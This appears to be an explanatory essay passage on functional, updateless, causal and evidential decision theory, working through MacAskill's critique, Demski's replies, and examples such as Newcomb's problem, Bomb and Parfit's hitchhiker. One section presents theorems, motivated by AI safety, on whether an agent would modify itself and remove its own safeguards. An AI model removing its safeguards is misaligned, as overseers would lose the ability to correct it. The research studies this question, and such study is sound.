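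Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, tries to avoid the impossible supposition by noting that "my decision algorithm" can mean either a particular function or whichever function the agent is running. A particular function could not have a different output, but the agent could have been running a different function. On the second reading, FDT still recommends one-boxing, and most people never face the impossibility because they don't know what algorithm they use. The problem returns for an agent that is certain which function it runs, such as an artificial agent with access to its source code. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem can be solved even then, but leaves open which solution is best.

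Taylor argued similarly that if her robot had taken Y, it would have had different source code and would have seen that code when it looked. Demski replied that worlds in which an agent was programmed differently might differ in other ways too. Suppose going left has always yielded 10 and going right yields 5. The most likely world in which the agent's program makes it go right, despite that experience, might be one where going right yields 100. The agent would then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation. Taylor thought it even stranger to imagine that a program built to maximise utility picks the worse option.

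A more recent LessWrong post, *Operationalizing FDT*, keeps the graph and proposes a way to construct it. You start with a guess about which logical facts depend on which, then check whether the facts are statistically independent where the graph implies they should be. If you already know the facts, you can rewind a logical inductor to when it was still uncertain about them, or check whether the shortest arguments for two facts share steps. To evaluate an action, you forget everything you observed downstream of it, cut its links to anything upstream, and suppose that you take it. The post acknowledges that the initial guess, which is the part of FDT that MacAskill said was missing, relies on intuition and that a proper version would eliminate it.

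### Predictors who go by nationality

Even with a graph, MacAskill thought FDT agents would usually two-box, because most predictors could rely on crude clues such as the supposed tendency of Scots to take one box. In another of his examples, the predictor paints a box the agent's favourite colour. At Newcomb's stakes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

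Demski was "basically sympathetic" and agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like. He mentioned a formal example, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what she predicted. The agent then treats her prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without fully simulating the agent, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets only $1,000. Demski treated such cases as additional requirements for a theory of logical counterfactuals.

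He also suggested that the Scots example might involve some logical dependence. Suppose a certain Scot two-boxes for reasons connected with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots grew up with. If that Scot's reasoning had led to one-boxing, the reasoning of the others who grew up with the tale might have too. But a change in 10% of Scots might not be enough to change the prediction.

Demski doubted that an FDT agent should one-box against every predictor. He distinguished evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. If both boxes are transparent, the problem is functional but not evidential, since an agent who can see the million learns nothing about it by choosing. Other problems may be evidential but not functional, and Demski expected Yudkowsky and Soares to prefer two-boxing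 in those. MacAskill replied in the published post that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

The Scots example is a poor test of this. As one commenter noted, an Englishman who knows he is English has no chance of the million if the predictor fills the box only for Scots. Given his nationality, his choice is no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent would two-box as well. A trait that agents cannot detect in themselves, such as an unknown gene, would make MacAskill's point better. In that case, at least the simplest version of EDT recommends taking one box, while FDT recommends taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this consistently, since an FDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason. But people who one-box in the gene case end up richer on average,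 and FDT's defenders can't cite the wealth of one-boxers as a reason to one-box when the predictor uses a simulation and then ignore it when the predictor uses a gene.

### Two calculators

To argue that FDT is indeterminate, MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means "positive", but different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill thought that only an arbitrary choice of interpretation could settle which. Whether an FDT agent should one-box or two-box would likewise depend on how we interpret the predictor's simulation.

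Demski said he was happy for FDT to require a fact about which computation is running, because he needed such facts anyway. He thought, for example, that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes. Anyone who denies these facts has to give up the view that minds are computations. This argument will persuade only readers who hold that view, and needing such facts for two purposes doesn't show that they exist.

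Another commenter answered more directly that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns each one's displays into the other's. If an agent says "one box" and its simulation says "une boîte", the difference in language doesn't matter, because the prediction still varies with the choice. This seems right about the calculators, since when ours shows 7336, the foreign one shows −7336, and you can work out either display from the other whatever the minus sign means.

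This doesn't answer the rest of MacAskill's argument. With a sufficiently contrived translation, a great many physical processes count as running a great many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different. Demski agreed that this was one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account of computation, and said that a successful account should not have this consequence. Levinstein and Soares also say that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of algorithmic similarity, though they think the classic problems don't require one. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* warns that without such a theory, FDT agents could reliably cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

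Demski also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, much as Bayesians treat probabilities. Two reasonable agents could then disagree about what depends on what without either being mistaken. He still thought the problem mattered, since "greater indeterminacy is still worse".

### Sudden switches

The last charge concerns cases between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose some physical process causes people to one-box and also causes the million to be in the box. MacAskill expects an FDT agent to treat this as a mere regularity and take both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor working out what the agent will do, FDT's advice must at some point switch to taking one box, which he finds implausible.

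Demski was puzzled, because every theory that picks the best option has sudden switches. Vaniver gave the example of choosing between two hotels. If the price of one rises a penny at a time, at some point you switch to the other.

A calculation shows how this works in Newcomb's problem. Let q be the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's choice, in which case it is always right. Otherwise, the box is full with some fixed probability r. Then

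EU(one box) = 1,000,000q + 1,000,000r(1 − q)

EU(two boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000r(1 − q)

One-boxing therefore gains 1,000,000q − 1,000 dollars over two-boxing, whatever r is. The advice flips at q = 0.001, but the values change smoothly. One-boxing loses $100 at q = 0.0009 and gains $100 at q = 0.0011. As with the hotels, the advice changes where the choice makes little difference.

This is a good reply if the agent is uncertain about the predictor. But MacAskill can stipulate that the agent knows every physical fact and that dependence is all or nothing. Then q can only be 0 or 1. When the process crosses the line between q = 0 and q = 1, the gain from one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000, so the options are never equally good. The hotel comparison doesn't cover this case, because the prices in it change gradually.

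Demski also pointed out that a tiny physical change can alter a problem's causal structure and so change CDT's advice. Cutting a wire can do this, but the cut is a physical event that explains why the outcome changes. In MacAskill's sequence, nothing comparable happens at the point where a process starts to count as a prediction.

Part of the sequence may be less troublesome than MacAskill thought. He assumed that FDT's advice would change as soon as a person looked at the process and filled the box accordingly. Vaniver disagreed, because the process would still be upstream of the agent's decision, so supposing a different decision would not change it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sets out a similar path from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. The lesion affects the desire to smoke in the first case and the agent's decision rule in the second. The paper suggests that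 critics of CDT should say where on the path they first disagree with it, and that the second case might be the most productive to debate because it is simpler than the later ones.

An FDT agent could avoid the jump if dependence came in degrees. Demski's fairy tale suggests this possibility, since a tenth of the Scots change along with the agent. If the chance of a full box rose gradually as the process came to resemble the agent's reasoning, q could measure the strength of the dependence, and the calculation above would hold even for an agent who knew every physical fact. But someone would first have to explain what makes one process depend on another to degree 0.001, which is a question about logical counterfactuals.

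## What it means for a decision theory to get the most utility

Even a fully specified FDT would need an argument for choosing it over its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that FDT agents get more utility. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging decision theories this way but finds the claim ambiguous.

### Judging acts and judging procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows two distinctions from moral philosophy. First, theories differ in what they assess, which he calls their evaluative focal point. A theory may assess acts, characters, dispositions or sets of rules, and it may use its assessment of one to assess another. For example, some rule-consequentialists judge sets of rules by their consequences but judge an act by whether it follows the best rules, so in their view the right act need not have the best consequences.

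Second, a criterion of rightness is different from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion for winning is to checkmate the opponent's king. A player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and will do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early.

Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for evaluating acts. MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares switched between several other standards, such as how agents do on average when they face a problem repeatedly, how much utility a theory achieves in practice, and how agents do in possible worlds other than their own. Most often they seemed to mean that an agent who ran FDT would get the most utility over a lifetime. That is a claim about decision procedures, so it doesn't compete with CDT's claims about acts.

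The best procedure also depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone should be glad that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replied that if people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. A commenter found the gene example baffling, since the daughter either has the gene or doesn't, and her decision theory can't change that. MacAskill's general point doesn't depend on this example. MacAskill also said that no human brain could constantly carry out the calculations of any of the three theories, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of rough heuristics.

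MacAskill's alternative is global CDT, which applies the causal standard to every focal point separately. The right act is the one with the best expected effects, the right disposition is the one with the best expected effects, and so on. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. MacAskill held that cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a disposition it is rational to have, so nothing is both rational and irrational.

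Demski was puzzled that MacAskill accepted this much but still saw no sense in which FDT gets more utility. He suggested another focal point, the output of an algorithm for a given input. This avoids the complaint about heuristics because it concerns the best response to one situation, rather than the best general procedure for a brain to run. He also argued that global CDT then favours Left in Bomb. An algorithm that outputs "Left" when it sees the bomb causes its owner to do well in such problems, provided that changing its output also changes what the predictor's simulation does.

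If you choose the algorithm before the predictor runs it, your choice affects her prediction, and a causal theorist will agree that "Left" is the better output. But changing only what the agent does now doesn't move the bomb, since the long-dead predictor has already placed it. MacAskill can therefore accept Demski's verdict about the algorithm and still say that taking Left is the wrong act.

Global CDT therefore endorses both the disposition to take Left and the act of taking Right, which is awkward because an agent can't combine them. Demski thought the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions. Distinguishing these levels carefully clarifies his demand but doesn't refute it. However, MacAskill had never accepted the demand, and his chess example gives a reason not to, since a good standard for judging choices need not be a good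 guide for making them.

### The sandwich objection

Demski took "gets the most utility" to mean getting the most expected utility under the prior. MacAskill noted that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard, and he gave a counterexample. Suppose you initially believe you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you then taste both and find you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under your prior, but you should obviously choose hummus.

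The objection fails because a policy can respond to what you taste, just as it could respond to the draws from Dai's urn. Suppose the prior gives a 60% chance that you will prefer avocado. Eating the sandwich you prefer is worth 1, and eating the other is worth 0. MacAskill compared only the two policies that ignore what you taste, which are always choosing avocado, worth 0.6, and always choosing hummus, worth 0.4. Choosing whichever you turn out to like is worth 1, so a UDT agent that likes hummus takes hummus.

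Demski acknowledged that following the best policy amounts to updating here but not in Bomb. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain when the two coincide. Let φ be the supposition that the agent gives a certain response to a certain observation, and let o range over everything it might observe. Then

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)

If φ has little effect on either the probabilities of the observations or the utility the agent can expect after the other observations, only the agent's current branch matters, and the agent behaves as if it had updated. Choosing hummus after liking hummus meets this condition. Bomb does not, because a policy of taking Left changes how likely the agent is to see a bomb.

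The same paper has a version of counterfactual mugging in which the right amount of updating depends on the predictor. Omega now asks for $10 and offers $100, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if that estimate is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

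A commenter on MacAskill's post explained the difference in purely causal terms. Suppose you are building an agent and know which problem it will face. In Newcomb's problem, building a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT tells you to build one. Nobody predicts the sandwich-eater's choice, so you would build an agent that follows its tastes. The commenter read FDT as turning this into a criterion of rightness, on which the right act is whatever the agent CDT tells you to build would do. This is probably the easiest version for a causal theorist to understand, but it doesn't explain why an agent that nobody built this way should act as if somebody had.

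### Parfit's hitchhiker as a game

Demski thought the standard was exact in single-player extensive-form games. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) had already proposed these games as a simplified model of the theory. Each game is a tree. At some nodes the branch is chosen at random with stated probabilities, at others the player chooses it, and every path ends in a utility. Nodes that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and the player has to use the same strategy at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. Predictors fit into this model if the tree includes both the simulated agent's choice and the real agent's choice.

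Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this works. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and her prediction is right 99% of the time. She cannot make it pay. Being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

In the tree, the agent first chooses in the driver's imagination whether to pay. Chance then determines whether she reads this correctly. If she expects payment, she drives the agent to the city, where it makes the choice for real. The imagined choice and the real one form a single information set, so there are two pure strategies:

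EU(pay) = −0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,990

EU(refuse) = −0.99 × $1,000,000 = −$990,000

The best strategy for the whole game is to pay. But once the agent is safe in the city, its best choice is to keep the $1,000. CDT and EDT agents make that choice, so the driver usually leaves them behind. Game theorists often require a strategy to be optimal in every later part of the game taken by itself, which they call subgame perfection. According to Demski, dropping this requirement gives you UDT, while keeping it gives you CDT's advice.

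This description is slightly imprecise, because a subgame can't contain only part of an information set. If the imagined and real choices share one, the city doesn't begin a subgame, so the requirement doesn't apply there. A CDT agent would object to the tree itself, because it knows that it is really in the city and would put the two choices in separate information sets. The best strategy would then be to pay in the driver's imagination and refuse in the city, at an average cost of $10,000. But the driver would then usually be wrong about this agent, whereas putting the choices in one information set builds her accuracy into the game.

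The short post *UDT as a Nash equilibrium* observes that ordinary expected utility maximisation is UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect recall, in which the player never forgets what it knew or did. The hitchhiker in the city doesn't remember choosing in the driver's imagination, so its game has imperfect recall. If you accept the game tree, Demski's standard is therefore ordinary game theory, and the dispute with CDT is about whether the tree is right.

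### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They granted that it could do worse in other problems, such as one in which a mind reader rewards people for following EDT. They could not define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes anybody who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. That agent always loses and a CDT agent might win, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was unfair to the FDT agent but had no general way to construct the equivalent problem for a CDT agent. They also said they did not know what it would formally mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

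MacAskill thought that claiming FDT does best in a class of problems nobody could define was a weak argument. He also thought that citing the classic cases begged the question, since a CDT theorist believes that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. His own example is a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

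Demski basically agreed and said that the FDT paper had "dropped the ball". It could have defined fairness rigorously in a simple setting. Extensive-form games don't need a separate definition of fairness, because the payoff depends only on the moves, so two agents who would make the same moves do equally well however they think. Such a game can't burn agents just for following FDT. Demski guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares left this setting out because they wanted more generality. They had focused on problems where logical uncertainty makes expected utility under the prior unclear, and a game tree can't represent these.

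Demski took the claim that FDT does better to mean that FDT takes the actions UDT would take. He mostly did not endorse the claim in cases where FDT acts differently.

Demski planned to explain all this in a longer response, including a view on which FDT's notion of optimality might be better than UDT's, but that response doesn't seem to have appeared. Of the later posts that link to MacAskill's critique, the closest is Demski's revised betting argument against CDT, from October 2020. It mentions Bomb only in passing, as an example of judging a theory by situations that its followers would almost never get into.

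### Whether its followers would keep it

MacAskill suggested that CDT and EDT could also claim to get the most utility across possible worlds, depending on which worlds one counts. Demski replied that each theory is optimal by its own standard, but that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often pick FDT, while FDT agents would keep theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that the correct theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists accept that CDT fails this test and see nothing irrational in that failure.

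The claim about CDT needs qualifying, because a CDT agent that could change its decision theory would adopt a hybrid rather than FDT. It would want to one-box against predictors who study it after the change, since its new disposition would cause them to fill the box. It would still two-box when the prediction had already been made, since changing its response would gain it nothing. In Bomb, the predictor died long ago, so a CDT agent has no reason to switch at all.

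Demski's October 2020 post also narrows the claim about EDT. If payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually takes, each choice affects only the branch where the agent makes it, and an EDT agent's earlier and later preferences agree. Ordinary Newcomb problems meet this condition. EDT agents want to commit themselves in advance in problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation it may never reach.

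Demski and colleagues later supplied a proof for UDT. Their interest came from AI safety, where it matters whether a system would remove its own safeguards, but the result is general. Some of an agent's actions may be self-modifications, which force it to respond in a certain way to some later observation. For any policy π, they define an effective policy, eff(π), that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If π has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, then under eff(π) the robot only pretends to, and later behaves as the rewired robot would have. The fairness assumption is that only effective behaviour matters:

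If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂)

The proof for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, starts with any policy π that involves self-modification. Its effective version, eff(π), contains none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means π and eff(π) have the same effective behaviour and, by fairness, the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, since it could do equally well without doing so.

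An agent using UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself and might then want to become a UDT 1.1 agent. Ruling this out requires another assumption, that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each response that policy prescribes also looks at least as good when considered alone. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall, so by the new assumption, that version's response to the same observation looks at least as good as the self-modification. Since that response isn't a self-modification, the agent can't strictly prefer to self-modify.

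The three authors were not satisfied with either result. In UDT 1.1, a single calculation settles every decision, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. In UDT 1.0, the trust comes from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In a third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule without knowing which acts the rule will produce. It must still either know or overestimate how good its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. The theorem also limits each self-modification to a single response.

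None of the theorems is about FDT, whose graphs are undefined, and none shows that UDT picks the rational act. The first proof never uses the assumption that the agent picks the best policy. An agent that always picked the policy with the lowest expected utility would also have no reason to modify itself, because under fairness, π and eff(π) get the same score. Self-endorsement can therefore at most rule theories out. Demski claimed little more than this in 2019, when he wrote that FDT might not be the only theory to endorse itself, if it even did, but that CDT and EDT clearly did not.

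### Demski's doubts about UDT

Earlier in 2019, Demski wrote in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that he could now say fairly concretely how UDT was "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail". He thought the theory made sense in single-player games without logical uncertainty, the setting he later used to argue against MacAskill, but broke down in other settings.

One difficulty arises when agents interact. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A UDT agent can adopt a policy of never swerving, and an opponent who knows this and responds sensibly will swerve. If both drivers are UDT agents, each tries to fix its policy before taking account of the other's, which Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A single agent can coordinate with itself from behind a veil of ignorance because all its possible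 selves share a prior. Separate agents have no reason to share a prior, and they can't learn what to expect from each other if they refuse to update.

The other difficulty is logical uncertainty. Thinking for longer changes an agent's beliefs, so it is a kind of updating, but a policy chosen before thinking rests on very poor beliefs. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", because the early prices in logical induction can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that would help, but in 2025 the problem was still unsolved and they had only conjectures about how to achieve this.

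Demski still thought it wise not to update on ordinary facts, and his doubts barely weaken his argument about Bomb, which has one living agent and a stipulated error rate. They matter more for the wider claims about FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. CDT agents stay at home, while FDT agents vote because they see that the others will reason as they do. This works if all ten reason alike. If they don't, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, and expected utility under one agent's prior no longer determines what the group should do.

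### Keeping commitments

In July 2026, a LessWrong contributor proposed giving up the claim that choices like taking Left are rational. Everyone agrees that binding yourself in advance can be beneficial, for example to refuse blackmail. The contributor proposed making a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study what this commitment covers. The contributor expected this approach to give the same practical advice as FDT, apart from differences over counterfactuals, without talk of changing the past.

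This is close to global CDT, since it lets MacAskill say that taking Left is an irrational act that comes from something rational. The contributor preferred it because it replaces many focal points with a single rule. It also covers cases the agent never anticipated. Suppose Omega's coin was always bound to land heads, and the agent first hears of the offer after the toss. A disposition to pay can no longer earn anything, so global CDT gives no reason to have one, but the agent would still have wanted to commit to paying before it knew how the coin would land.

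The proposal doesn't give MacAskill's agent a reason to take Left if the agent never made the commitment, and it doesn't imply that breaking the commitment is irrational. Its author did not think it was the final answer and doubted that anyone could avoid the metaphysical questions for good. In the author's retelling of Bomb, the agent weeps, reaches for the other box and finds that it can't betray its past self. The author concedes that whether a real person could keep the commitment at that point is an empirical question.
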